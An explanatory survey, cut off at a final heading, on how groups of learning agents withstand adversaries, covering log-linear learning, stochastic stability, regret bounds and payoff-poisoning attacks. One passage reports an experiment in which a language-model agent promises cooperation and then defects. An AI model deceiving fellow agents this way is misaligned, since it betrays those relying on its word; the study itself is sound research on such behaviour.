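# Robustness of multi-agent learning to adversarial agents: worst-case guarantees and stochastically stable outcomes

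## What does it mean for a group of learning agents to be robust to an adversary?

Multi-agent learning is the study of groups in which each agent (a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program) keeps adjusting its choices to what the others do. No central controller directs such a group, so its collective behaviour depends on the learning rule its members follow. Engineers have used such rules to control wind farms and sensor networks, and economists have used them to explain how conventions arise and spread. Paarporn, Canty and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games* that guarantees of good group behaviour usually depend on every agent following the rule.

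An adversarial agent is a participant that does not follow the rule and may act to harm the group. Two common ways to judge how well a group withstands such an agent are worst-case guarantees and stochastic stability. A worst-case guarantee bounds the harm for every equilibrium, or every behaviour of an adversary, in a stated class. Stochastic stability concerns the outcome the group occupies almost all the time when its members make rare random mistakes. The two can give very different results for the same group.

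### The coordination game

Two agents each choose between option x and option y. If both choose x, each earns 1+α. If both choose y, each earns 1, and if their choices differ, both earn nothing. The payoff gain α, which is positive, is how much more each agent earns when both choose x than when both choose y. This is a coordination game, meaning that agents do best by choosing the same option as those they interact with. *The Dynamics of Social Innovation* (Young, 2010) illustrates it with two ways of making a deal, a handshake (y) and a written contract (x). The contract is better for both parties, but they make no deal if one insists on a contract and the other thinks a handshake is enough.

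The game extends to a network, where each agent makes one choice, plays it against all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. The running example is a ring of ten agents, each with two neighbours, with a payoff gain of 0.3. The group earns 26 if all ten play x (2.6 each) and 20 if all ten play y (2 each). Efficiency is the group's total payoff divided by the highest total it could reach, so it is 100% at all-x and 77% at all-y.

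Both of these are equilibria, meaning that no single agent gains by changing its own choice. If one agent switches while the rest stay, its payoff drops from 2.6 to 0 in all-x and from 2 to 0 in all-y. A ring in all-y therefore stays there, although every agent would gain if all switched together. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) note in *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems* that all-x and all-y are equilibria on any network. Some networks also have others. Take two triangles of agents joined by a single link, one triangle on x and the other on y. The y agent at the link earns 2 by staying and would earn only 1.3 by switching, so the split persists. The ring has no such mixed equilibrium, because a y agent next to an x agent earns at most 1 by staying and at least 1.3 by switching.

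Coordination games on networks also have a potential function, which assigns a number to each joint choice. When one agent switches, the potential changes by exactly that agent's gain or loss. The potential is the sum of 1.3 for every link between two x agents and 1 for every link between two y agents. This is half the group's total payoff, since both agents on a link receive its payoff. All-x has potential 13 and all-y has 10. If one agent switches to x when all the others play y, it loses the payoff of 1 from each of its two links, and the potential falls from 10 to 8. Every self-interested move raises the potential, and all-x and all-y are both local maxima, with all-x the higher.

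### Log-linear learning

Agents that only ever moved uphill would never get from the lower peak to the higher one. Log-linear learning, which the economist Lawrence Blume proposed in 1993, allows occasional steps down. At each step chance picks one agent to revise its choice while the others repeat theirs. The agent compares U(x) and U(y), the payoffs it would get from each option given what its neighbours are now doing, and chooses x with probability

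exp(β·U(x)) / [exp(β·U(x)) + exp(β·U(y))].

The parameter β is the precision. At β = 0 the agent chooses each option with probability 1/2, and as β grows, the probability that it picks the better option approaches 1. The rule gets its name because, as Young explains, the difference between the log probabilities of the two options equals β times the difference in their payoffs. For an agent on the ring, the probability of choosing x is as follows.

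| Precision β | Both neighbours on x | One neighbour on each | Both neighbours on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 93% | 57% | 12% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 65% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 99.9998% | 82% | 0.005% |

At β = 2, an agent surrounded by y tries x in 1.8% of its revisions, while an agent surrounded by x tries y in about 0.55%. Agents make a mistake less often when it loses them more payoff, and leaving x loses more than leaving y. Agents on the border between the two options also favour x. In the long run, the group spends most of its time at all-x, and nearly all of it when β is high, as one can calculate exactly from the potential. All-x is therefore the stochastically stable outcome, meaning the joint choice whose long-run probability does not shrink to zero as random mistakes become vanishingly rare. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced this definition in 1990.

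The outcome that noise selects may in general depend on the network, the behavioural rule and the way people make mistakes, according to the survey of earlier results in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (2023), but on every network log-linear learning selects the joint choice with the highest potential. Young describes the main alternative, a uniform-error rule under which an agent errs with the same small probability however much the error lowers its payoff.

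### Kinds of adversarial agent

The simplest adversarial agent is a committed agent, which always plays the same option. In *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games*, Paarporn, Alizadeh and Marden (2019) model an adversary that forces chosen members of the network to commit. They compare these members to loyal customers of a brand or staunch supporters of a party. A committed member still belongs to the group, so its payoff counts towards the total.

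Brown and colleagues study a weaker kind of interference, in which the adversary poses as an extra neighbour of certain victims and always plays y. Each victim then expects an additional payoff of 1 from choosing y. A victim on the ring whose two real neighbours play x gets 2.6 from x and now 1 from y, so it still prefers x, and all-x is still an equilibrium. But at β = 2 the chance that it chooses y when it revises rises from 0.55% to 3.9%, so y is more likely to appear. A victim with one real neighbour on each option switches its preference from x to y, since y now gives 2 and x gives 1.3, so y also spreads more easily.

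How much an adversary achieves depends on what it knows and how fast it can react. Brown and colleagues distinguish three types: one that picks its victims once, knowing the network; one that draws new victims at random at every step; and one that picks new victims in response to what everyone is currently playing. The adversary in *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior* can also promote x to some victims and y to others. Neighbours who choose different options get a payoff of zero from their interaction, so an adversary trying to lower the total payoff may do better by keeping neighbouring stretches of the ring on different options than by converting everybody to y.

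A false neighbour corrupts the payoffs that agents observe, but only by adding a fixed bonus to one option. An adversary that could alter those observations arbitrarily could make either option look better to a victim, and log-linear learning would respond to the false payoffs just as it does to true ones.

The most general kind of adversary is the Byzantine agent, which may behave in any way. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals camped around a city, trying to agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them send conflicting messages. They proved that, with purely oral messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. In games, the honest agents may not know how many Byzantine agents there are. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) assume this in *Decentralized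 online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games*, where the honest agents also face random fluctuations. Their algorithm combines variance reduction, a standard remedy for randomness, with robust aggregation, a standard remedy for false reports, since neither can be relied on to handle both problems.

The type of adversary a designer plans for matters. *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games* (2020) studies how much performance is lost when a network is designed against the wrong type.

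### Three choices behind a measure of robustness

Any single figure for robustness rests on a choice of which outcomes count, who chooses the disturbance, and over what time.

A group can be judged by its worst equilibrium or by the outcome it typically occupies in the long run. On the undisturbed ring, the worst equilibrium is all-y, with 77% efficiency, and the long-run outcome selected by noise is all-x, with 100%. The 77% figure is a lower bound that holds at any equilibrium, wherever the group started and however it got there, while the 100% figure relies on log-linear learning, high precision and a long wait.

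The disturbance may come from chance, as with random mistakes, or from an opponent who looks for the most harmful option available. Either way of choosing outcomes can apply with or without an opponent, so "worst adversary" and "worst equilibrium" are different ideas. The table gives the efficiency of the ring in all four cases. Where there is an adversary, it has two false neighbours and must choose its victims once and keep them.

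| Outcome that counts | No adversary | Worst choice of two fixed victims |
|---|---|---|
| Worst equilibrium | 77% (all-y) | 64% (eight agents on y, two on x) |
| Selected by noise | 100% (all-x) | 100% (all-x) |

The 64% arises when the adversary places its victims at the two ends of a stretch of eight y agents. Each victim gets 2 from y, counting the false neighbour, and would get 1.3 from x, so it stays on y. The two remaining agents are neighbours and stay on x. The real payoffs total 16.6 out of a possible 26, less than at all-y, because two links now yield nothing. Noise does not select this arrangement, though, because its potential is only 10.3, compared with 13 at all-x. The false neighbours raise the potential of all-y from 10 to 12, which is also below 13.

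If the same adversary may instead choose two new victims at every step in response to the current state, a result by Brown and colleagues implies that it can make all-y the noise-selected outcome, which lowers efficiency to 77%. The bottom right cell therefore depends on the class of adversary allowed, just as a worst-case guarantee does. Much of the literature on adversaries in coordination games uses this combined measure. In the risk-security paper, for example, Paarporn and colleagues take the worst stochastically stable outcome for each attack, then look for the greatest loss of efficiency across all attacks and all connected networks.

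Guarantees also differ in the time span they cover. Stochastic stability describes the very long run, and Brown and colleagues found in simulations of a ten-agent ring that it was a poor guide to how quickly an adversary first drove the group to all-y. Other guarantees, such as bounds on regret, hold over any stated number of rounds. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned by playing the best single fixed option in hindsight. The long-run analysis also requires the rules of the process to stay the same. An adversary that reacts only to the current state meets that condition, since the same state always brings the same response. One that reacts to the whole history may not, and it is unclear how to apply the usual method to games that change with their history. *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments* (2021) addresses this problem.

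### Why mistakes are not a model of attack

A group of agents that copes with random mistakes may not cope with sabotage, because an adversary can deviate persistently. On the ring with β = 2, an agent with both neighbours on x has less than a one in 10^22 chance of choosing y by mistake in ten consecutive revisions, whereas a committed agent chooses y every time. An ordinary agent that chooses y by mistake will probably return to x at its next revision.

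An adversary differs even more from random mistakes when it coordinates several agents. An agent between two others that both play y does better to play y too. When everyone else plays x, independent mistakes lead both outer agents to play y only about three times in 100,000. An adversary that controls those two agents can make them always play y, and the agent between them then plays y in 98% of its revisions. Raising the precision makes mistakes rarer but does not help against the adversary, because its two agents keep playing y and the agent between them follows even more reliably. The adversary therefore still has this influence in the limit that defines stochastic stability, where the probability of a mistake goes to zero.

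An experiment with language models roughly illustrates the difference between constant and intermittent deviation. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four models play a game in which each earned 10 if all four cooperated. A model that defected earned 3 whatever the others did, and a model that cooperated while any other defected earned nothing. Before each round, every model broadcast one word. Without an adversary, all four cooperated in 77% of rounds. When one agent always promised to cooperate and always defected, the figure was necessarily 0%. The researchers call this agent Byzantine, but its behaviour is fixed, so it is closer to a committed agent that lies. When the agent defected at random half the time, all four cooperated in 12% of rounds.

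That 12% is the more informative result. If the other three models had behaved as they did without an adversary, full cooperation should have occurred in at least 38% of rounds. Instead, their own rate of cooperation fell from 97% in the first round to 48% in the fifth, compared with a fall from 98% to 38% with the constant defector. Of the 65-point fall in full cooperation, the defector's own choices thus account for about 39 points and the honest agents' reactions for about 26. The experiment is small, with 20 five-round games in each condition, and it used models released in 2024. An agent that defects in half of all rounds is also very different from one that makes a rare mistake.

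## How does random noise select one outcome in the long run?

Without mistakes, the ring of ten settles at all-x or all-y, depending on where it starts and the order in which agents revise their choices. If agents occasionally make mistakes, the group can move between the two, and the share of time it spends at each in the long run depends only on the payoffs and the learning rule.

### From a learning rule to a Markov chain

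A Markov chain is a process that moves at random among a set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Under log-linear learning, the state is the joint choice of all the agents, and the learning rule determines the probabilities of moving between states. The ring has 2^10 = 1,024 states, since each of the ten agents plays x or y. Suppose β = 2 and every agent plays x. Agent 1 is chosen to revise with probability 0.1, and it then errs by playing y with probability 0.0055. The ring therefore moves to the state in which only agent 1 plays y with probability 0.1 × 0.0055 = 0.00055.

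This chain is irreducible, meaning that it can get from any state to any other. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2018), in *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*, prove this by changing one agent at a time: agent 1 moves to its choice in the target state, then agent 2, and so on. Every step is possible because log-linear learning gives every option a positive probability. Because an agent may repeat its current choice, the chain is also aperiodic, meaning that its visits to a state do not follow a fixed cycle.

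A finite chain with both properties has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of probabilities for the states that stays the same after another step of the process. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, interprets each probability as the share of the first T periods that the process spends in that state as T becomes arbitrarily large. Without mistakes, the chain is not irreducible, because no path leads out of all-x or all-y. One stationary distribution then puts all its weight on all-x, another puts all its weight on all-y, and any mixture of the two is also stationary.

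The same construction works for agents with memory. In *The Price of Stochastic Anarchy*, Chung, Ligett and colleagues model players who remember the last z rounds, and the state is everything they remember. Each player follows its rule with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an option uniformly at random. Any remembered history can replace any other within z rounds, because every player might pick at random in each of those rounds.

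### The limit as mistakes vanish

Each level of noise has its own stationary distribution, and stochastic stability concerns the limit of these distributions as the noise goes to zero.

Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, introduced stochastic stability because the evolutionarily stable strategy, a standard concept in biology for a strategy that a few mutants cannot displace, does not capture long-run stability when random effects keep arriving. Chung and colleagues distinguish stochastically stable states, which withstand persistent noise, from evolutionarily stable strategies, which withstand single shocks.

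Three 1993 papers brought the idea into economics. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a finite population in which successful strategies spread but mutations can occur in every period. They found that ongoing mutations drastically reduce the set of equilibria, and called the remaining ones "long-run equilibria". Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, had players sample what others had done in the past and then choose their best option. When players make occasional mistakes, the society sometimes switches from one convention to another, and as mistakes become rarer, only some conventions keep a positive probability. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, placed players on a lattice where each interacts directly with only a few neighbours, and compared this local interaction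 with global interaction across the whole population.

Time must run to infinity at a fixed level of noise before the noise shrinks. If the noise vanishes first, agents on a ring that starts at all-y make no mistakes and never leave that state. Brown and colleagues define strict stochastic stability with a single time T after which the group must almost certainly be at the selected outcome, for every precision β above some level. Taken literally, this definition cannot be satisfied by all-x on the ring from a start at all-y, because the first mistake takes longer as β rises, so T has to depend on β.

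### Long-run probabilities from the potential function

When a game has a potential function and its players use log-linear learning, there is an exact formula for the stationary distribution. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, gives it as a theorem. If Φ(a) is the potential of the joint choice a, the long-run probability of a is

exp(β·Φ(a)) / [sum of exp(β·Φ(b)) over all joint choices b].

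The long-run probabilities are proportional to exp(β·Φ) because opposite moves balance. When two joint choices a and b differ only in one agent's choice, the probability of moving from a to b, divided by the probability of moving from b to a, is exp(β × that agent's gain from the move to b). The agent's gain equals the change in potential, so this ratio is exp(β·[Φ(b) − Φ(a)]). If the group spends time at a and b in proportion to exp(β·Φ), it moves from a to b as often as from b to a. This holds for every such pair, so another step leaves the probabilities unchanged. They therefore form a stationary distribution, which is the only one the chain has.

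On the ring, all-x has potential 13 and all-y has potential 10. The difference is nα = 3, the number of links times the payoff gain, so the odds of all-x over all-y are exp(βnα) = exp(3β), or about 403 to 1 at β = 2. Summing the formula over all 1,024 states gives the total needed to compute each state's long-run probability.

| Precision β | Odds of all-x over all-y | Time at all-x | Time at all-y | Time in mixed states | Average efficiency |
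|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 44% |
| 1 | 20 | 20% | 1.0% | 79% | 75% |
| 2 | 403 | 89% | 0.2% | 11% | 97% |
| 5 | 3.3 million | 99.997% | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 99.999% |

All-x is the stochastically stable outcome whichever row describes the actual group, because stochastic stability refers only to the limit of high β. But at β = 1 the group spends most of its time in mixed states, and its average efficiency is 75%, slightly below the 77% of all-y, the worst equilibrium. A bound that covers every equilibrium does not apply to a group that is rarely at one. For this reason, Auletta and colleagues propose judging a group by its expected total payoff under the stationary distribution at the actual value of β.

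Group size also matters at a fixed level of noise. On a ring of 100 agents at β = 2, the odds of all-x over all-y rise to about 10^26 to 1, yet all 100 agents play x only 31% of the time, because in such a large group at least one agent is usually playing y. On average, over 97% of the agents play x, so for large groups the share of agents playing each option is more informative than the probability of perfect agreement.

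The distribution gives only the probability that a group is in each state at a given moment. Of 1,000 separate rings that have run for long enough at β = 2, about 887 would be at all-x, 111 in mixed states and two at all-y. Young writes that such a process typically stays under one norm for long periods, broken by bursts of activity in which another norm replaces it. Communities that do not interact may therefore follow different norms under identical conditions. If the precision is high, a ring that recently started from all-y will probably still be near it.

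The formula still applies when agents have personal tastes for an option, as long as those tastes are fixed, because each agent's enjoyment of its own choice adds to the potential. The formula also covers an adversary whose false neighbours keep the same victims, since each false neighbour acts like a fixed taste for y.

### Resistance and rooted trees

Many learning processes have no potential function, and an adversary that responds to the current state can remove one that exists. Paarporn and colleagues therefore cannot use the potential to find the stochastically stable outcome against such an adversary. They use a general method that Young developed from the work of the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell on systems with small random disturbances.

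The method first measures how improbable each transition is. The resistance of a transition is the exponent r for which its probability shrinks in proportion to ε^r as the noise level ε goes to zero. More exactly, in the version that *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) uses, the probability divided by ε^r must approach a positive, finite limit. A transition that can happen without any mistake has resistance zero.

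Under the uniform-error rule, ε is the error rate and resistance is the number of mistakes a transition requires. Under log-linear learning, ε = exp(−β), and resistance is the payoff the revising agent gives up compared with its best option. An agent on the ring whose neighbours both play x gives up 2.6 by choosing y. At β = 2, ε is about 0.135, so the probability of that mistake is about 0.135^2.6, or 0.0055.

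A recurrent class is a set of states that the process without mistakes cannot leave once it has entered, and within which it can get from any state to any other. The ring has two recurrent classes, each containing one state, all-x or all-y. The resistance from one recurrent class to another is the lowest total resistance of any path from the first to the second.

Leaving all-x for all-y takes the following steps.

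1. One agent switches to y while both its neighbours play x, and gives up 2.6.
2. The stretch of y agents then grows one agent at a time. Each of the next eight agents has one neighbour on each option, and gives up 0.3 by choosing y.
3. The last x agent now has both neighbours on y and gains by switching, so this step has resistance zero.

The total is 2.6 + 8 × 0.3 = 5. For a ring of n agents it is 2(1+α) + (n−2)α, which simplifies to 2 + nα. Leaving all-y has a total resistance of only 2, whatever the size of the ring, because the first agent loses 2 by switching to x and each agent at the border then gains by joining it. A single mistake is therefore enough to move the ring from all-y to all-x, whereas the reverse move takes nine.

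Rooted trees make it possible to compare any number of recurrent classes. Each class is a point in the tree, one point is the root, and every other point has one outgoing arrow, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. The resistance of a tree is the sum of the resistances of its arrows. The stochastic potential of a class is the lowest resistance of any tree rooted at that class. Young's theorem states that the stochastically stable states are exactly those in the recurrent classes with the lowest stochastic potential. Despite the similar names, a stable outcome has a high potential but a low stochastic potential.

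With two classes, each tree has only one arrow. The tree rooted at all-x is the arrow from all-y and has resistance 2, while the tree rooted at all-y has resistance 5. All-x has the lower stochastic potential, so noise selects it. The gap of 3 equals the gap between the potentials of 13 and 10, and it gives the same odds, ε^(2−5) = exp(3β). *Binary Log-Linear Learning with Stochastic Communication Links* (2014) reports the same agreement for a variant of log-linear learning, where the joint choices with the highest potential are also those with the lowest stochastic potential.

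Trees are needed when there are more than two classes, because the easiest path to one class may pass through others. Each tree describes one way to reach its root from every other class, and its resistance is the exponent of ε in its probability. As ε shrinks, the tree with the lowest resistance becomes far more probable than the rest. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) applies this reasoning to a recent learning rule.

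Young's 1996 paper illustrates the calculation with three norms for property in marriage. If one spouse owns everything, the owner gets 5 and the other gets 1. If they own it jointly, each gets 3. Spouses who propose different arrangements get nothing. Apart from inertia and random errors, people choose their best reply to what the other sex proposed in the previous period. Resistance here is therefore the share of one sex that must err before the other sex switches. Under sole ownership by husbands, wives get 1. If more than a sixth of the men mistakenly proposed sole ownership by wives, which is worth 5 to wives, the wives would switch to proposing it too. The other resistances are calculated in the same way.

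| From | To husband as owner | To joint ownership | To wife as owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband as owner | – | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Joint ownership | 3/8 | – | 3/8 |
| Wife as owner | 1/6 | 1/4 | – |

Each norm is the root of three trees. The lowest-resistance tree for joint ownership runs from one kind of sole ownership to the other and then to joint ownership, for a total resistance of 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12. The lowest-resistance tree for either kind of sole ownership totals 1/6 + 3/8 = 13/24. Noise therefore selects joint ownership, although a couple's total payoff is 6 under all three norms. Young explains that a few errors are enough to make a very dissatisfied group try something else, which makes unequal norms easy to dislodge. He also warns against taking the result too literally, because the model is highly simplified.

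### Why the selected outcome need not be the best

On the ring, noise selects the outcome with the highest total payoff. The stag hunt, a game with two hunters, shows that this is not a general rule. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria.

When both hunters hunt stag, one who switches to hare by mistake gives up 1. The other would now get nothing from stag and 3 from hare, so it switches too without giving anything up. When both hunt hare, one who switches to stag gives up 3, and the other then gains by following. Leaving stag therefore has a resistance of 1 and leaving hare has a resistance of 3, so noise selects hare. At β = 2, log-linear learners both hunt hare about 98% of the time and both hunt stag less than 2% of the time. When both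 hunt hare, the pair's total payoff is 6 out of a possible 8, an efficiency of 75%.

Hare is the risk-dominant option, meaning the better choice for a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either. Against such a partner, hare gives 3 and stag gives 2 on average. Stag is better only if the other hunter chooses it more than three-quarters of the time. Auletta and colleagues recount Blume's result that log-linear learning with high precision concentrates on the risk-dominant equilibrium in coordination games with two players and two options. Young extends this result to networks, where the potential is highest when everybody plays the risk-dominant option, even if another option would be better for all. *The Evolution of Conventions* finds that with more than two options, the stochastically stable outcome need not be the risk-dominant one.

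In the game on the ring, x is the better option. It is also risk-dominant, because it gives 0.65 on average against a neighbour equally likely to play either option, while y gives 0.5. The two properties coincide because agents who fail to coordinate get nothing, whichever option they chose, so neither option is safer. Young's 1996 paper proves a related result for games of this kind with any number of options and classes of people. Under his rule of best replies with inertia and errors, noise selects an outcome with no alternative that would be better for every class at once.

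The stag hunt breaks this condition because a hunter who chooses hare gets a payoff even when the other does not. The group's loss depends on the size of that payoff, h. A hunter who switches alone loses 4 − h when both were choosing stag and h when both were choosing hare, so noise selects hare whenever h is above 2. When h is just above 2, the hunters still choose hare almost all the time at high precision, and they earn little more than half of what they would earn if both chose stag.

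## What can be guaranteed whatever the adversarial agents do?

The long-run probabilities in the previous section hold only if every agent follows the learning rule. When some agents may do anything, a guarantee can depend only on what the remaining agents can secure for themselves. The usual guarantee limits an agent's regret, and in some games it also limits the harm to the whole group.

### External and swap regret

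Suppose an agent plays T rounds and chooses option b in round t with probability p_t(b). Let u_t(b) be the payoff that option b would give in that round, considering what all the others did. The agent's external regret, which is the regret defined earlier, is

max over options a of [Σ_t u_t(a)] − Σ_t Σ_b p_t(b)·u_t(b).

The second term is the agent's own earnings, averaged over its random choices.

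Swap regret compares the agent with a larger set of alternatives. A swap rule φ replaces every use of one option with another, such as paper wherever the agent played rock. Swap regret is the most that any such rule would have gained:

max over rules φ of Σ_t Σ_b p_t(b)·[u_t(φ(b)) − u_t(b)].

Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors in turn, and an agent plays the same option each time, so every round is a tie. Any fixed option would also have broken even, so the agent's external regret is zero. But the agent would have won every round if it had replaced rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, so its swap regret is one win per round. In games with only two options, such as the coordination game on the ring, swap regret is at most twice external regret when external regret is positive, so the distinction matters little.

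In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the two players' average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium if both have low external regret. In other games, the average of the agents' joint choices is close to a correlated equilibrium if all agents have low swap regret. This is a probability distribution over joint choices in which no agent, told only its own part, would gain by playing something else. Both results require every agent's regret to be low, but an agent can limit its own regret without help from the others.

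### A bound that holds against any opponent

*Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, by Blum and Mansour, presents algorithms that do nearly as well as the best fixed action against any opponent. A standard one, often called Hedge, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(η·U), where U is the total payoff the action would have earned so far and η is the learning rate. Log-linear learning uses a similar formula, but with the payoff each action would earn now instead of its past total.

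For m options with payoffs between 0 and 1, the argument runs as follows.

1. Give each option the weight exp(η·U). The total weight W starts at m.
2. If the agent's expected payoff in a round is g, then W grows in that round by a factor of at most exp(η·g + η²/8). This is a standard inequality for bounded quantities.
3. After T rounds, log W is therefore at most log m + η·G + η²T/8, where G is the agent's total expected payoff.
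4. W is at least the weight of the best option, so log W is at least η·U*, where U* is that option's total payoff.
5. Combining the two, the regret U* − G is at most (log m)/η + ηT/8. The best choice of η makes this √(T·log m / 2).

With two options and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 59, or 0.006 per round. The argument does not depend on where the payoffs come from, so the other agents may be committed, colluding or Byzantine, provided they cannot see the agent's random choice before making their own.

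No algorithm can do much better against every opponent. Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of the two options pays 1. Over 10,000 rounds, any agent earns 5,000 on average, but the option that happens to pay more often yields about 5,040, so the average regret is about 40.

Log-linear learning has no such protection. Suppose both of an agent's neighbours on the ring are adversaries that switch options just after each time the agent revises its choice. At β = 2, the agent earns about 0.03 per round, although it would earn 1.3 by always playing x.

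An agent on the ring that uses Hedge is guaranteed much more. If its neighbours play x a share q of the time, always playing x earns 2.6q per round and always playing y earns 2(1−q). The larger of these is never below 1.13, which it reaches when q is 43%. Payoffs on the ring go up to 2.6, so the regret bound for 10,000 rounds is 2.6 × 59, or about 153, which is 0.015 per round. The agent therefore averages at least 1.115 per round even if both neighbours are adversaries, but this is only 43% of what it would earn at all-x.

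### Faster learning when everyone follows the same algorithm

Unlike the coin in the example, agents that all learn gradually are predictable. If each agent changes its strategy only slightly from round to round, everybody's payoffs also change only slightly, so the last round's payoffs are a good forecast of the next round's. Optimistic learning uses this forecast. Its simplest form is Hedge with the latest payoffs counted twice, once as history and once as a prediction.

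An optimistic algorithm's regret depends on the squared errors of its predictions. When both players of a zero-sum game use such an algorithm, the squared errors shrink so quickly that their sum, and therefore each player's regret, stays bounded however long they play. Their average strategies then approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/T instead of 1/√T. For n players with m options each, the best swap regret bound cited in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) is proportional to n·m^(5/2)·log T.

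The speed-up may take many rounds to matter. Ignoring constant factors, with ten agents and two options each, that bound falls below a standard one that grows with √T only after nearly 400,000 rounds.

It also depends on everyone following the algorithm. An opponent that changes its strategy abruptly every round makes every prediction wrong, so the sum of squared errors grows in proportion to T. If the learning rate was chosen for well-behaved opponents, regret may then grow in proportion to T too. One earlier remedy is to monitor how much the payoffs vary and switch to a smaller learning rate if they vary too much. This restores the √T bound, but an opponent that deviates from the algorithm only briefly can also trigger the switch.

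### Regret that grows with the amount of deviation

Tsuchiya and colleagues' algorithm has a regret bound that rises gradually with the amount of misbehaviour. They measure a player's cumulative deviation, C, by adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities the player uses and those the algorithm prescribes, over all options and rounds. Playing y when the algorithm prescribes x adds 2 to C, because the probabilities of both options are off by 1. A cumulative deviation of 100 could therefore come from 50 such rounds, or from 10,000 rounds in which half a percentage point of probability is on the wrong option.

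For a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1, let C_own be the player's own deviation and C_opp its opponent's. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the player's regret is at most

min{ √(1 + C_own + C_opp), √T } + C_own.

The opponent's deviation appears only under a square root because the algorithm adapts its learning rate. The rate starts high and falls as the squared changes in payoffs accumulate, which keeps regret proportional to the square root of their sum. Payoffs are bounded, so each unit of deviation adds at most a fixed amount to this sum. The remaining changes come from the players' ordinary learning. Tsuchiya and colleagues limit these by adding the two players' regret bounds. Each bound contains a negative term whose size grows with that player's movement, and the two regrets in a zero-sum game cannot sum to less than zero, so the players' total movement cannot be large.

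A player loses more from its own deviation because the algorithm cannot correct a choice that the player overrides. Suppose one option always yields 0 and every other option yields 1. A player that chooses the bad option against the algorithm's advice loses 1 each time, whatever the learning rate. Tsuchiya and colleagues use this example to prove that the linear term is unavoidable. They also prove that, for any learning algorithm, there are games in which a deviation of C leaves at least one player's prescribed strategy with regret of order √C.

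The table gives the rough size of the regret bound for T = 10,000, again leaving out logarithms and constants.

| Deviation | Adaptive learning rate | Switch to a cautious rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Opponent deviates by 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Player itself deviates by 100 | 110 | 200 |
| Opponent deviates without limit | 100 | 100 |

The adaptive algorithm's advantage over the cautious one is greatest against an opponent that deviates a little. A committed agent that always plays y when the algorithm prescribes x accumulates a deviation of 20,000 over these rounds, and the adaptive algorithm guarantees no more than the cautious one against such an agent.

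In games with many players, the swap regret bound has the same form. The sum of all players' deviations appears under the square root, and each player's own deviation enters linearly. Tsuchiya and colleagues note that this gives players an incentive to follow the algorithm. That incentive does not apply to an adversary that aims to harm the others, since it has no reason to care about its own regret.

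### Corrupting what one agent observes

An adversary may also interfere with the payoffs an agent sees. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that doing this to a single agent can move a whole group away from its equilibrium. The paper studies strongly monotone games, where agents choose from a continuous range and the payoffs satisfy a condition that ensures a single equilibrium. One example is a market in which firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

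The attacker gives the victim false payoffs that make a different choice look best. It chooses payoffs that are false only while the victim is still experimenting, so at the new equilibrium the victim sees the true payoff for its actual choice.

For example, in a market with the same parameters as their ten-firm simulation, each firm produces 16.4 units and earns 13.4 at the true equilibrium. If the adversary shifts one firm's apparent best output down by 5.5 units, the group settles where that firm produces 6.4 units and earns 5.5, while the other firms each produce 17.4 and earn 15.1. The victim could raise its profit to 7.0 by producing 11.9 units, but if it tried this, the adversary would show it a profit of only 4.0. The adversary does not need to falsify anything as long as the victim stays at 6.4.

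Since the victim experiments less as it learns, the adversary's total interference grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. It grows at most in proportion to T^(5/6) against the fastest algorithm Yao and colleagues consider. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and constants are ignored, this bound averages 0.22 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.10 over a million.

Tsuchiya and colleagues also allow corrupted observations, and their regret bounds still hold because their agents learn the payoff of every action in each round, and corruption is measured by the largest error across all actions. In the market example, the victim would see the false profit for 11.9 units in every round, whether or not it chose that output, so the corruption would grow in proportion to T. By contrast, Yao and colleagues' agents see only the payoff of the action they take, and only errors in that payoff count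 towards the adversary's budget.

The attack needs more corruption to succeed against a slower learner. Yao and colleagues prove that the fastest algorithm still converges to the true equilibrium if the total corruption grows more slowly than T^0.75. With a slower learning rate, the same algorithm withstands corruption up to nearly T^0.95, but without an attack its squared distance from equilibrium shrinks only as T^(−0.1) instead of T^(−0.5). To choose the rate well, a designer must estimate how much corruption to expect. The attack also requires full knowledge of the victim's payoff function.

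### From one agent's regret to the group's welfare

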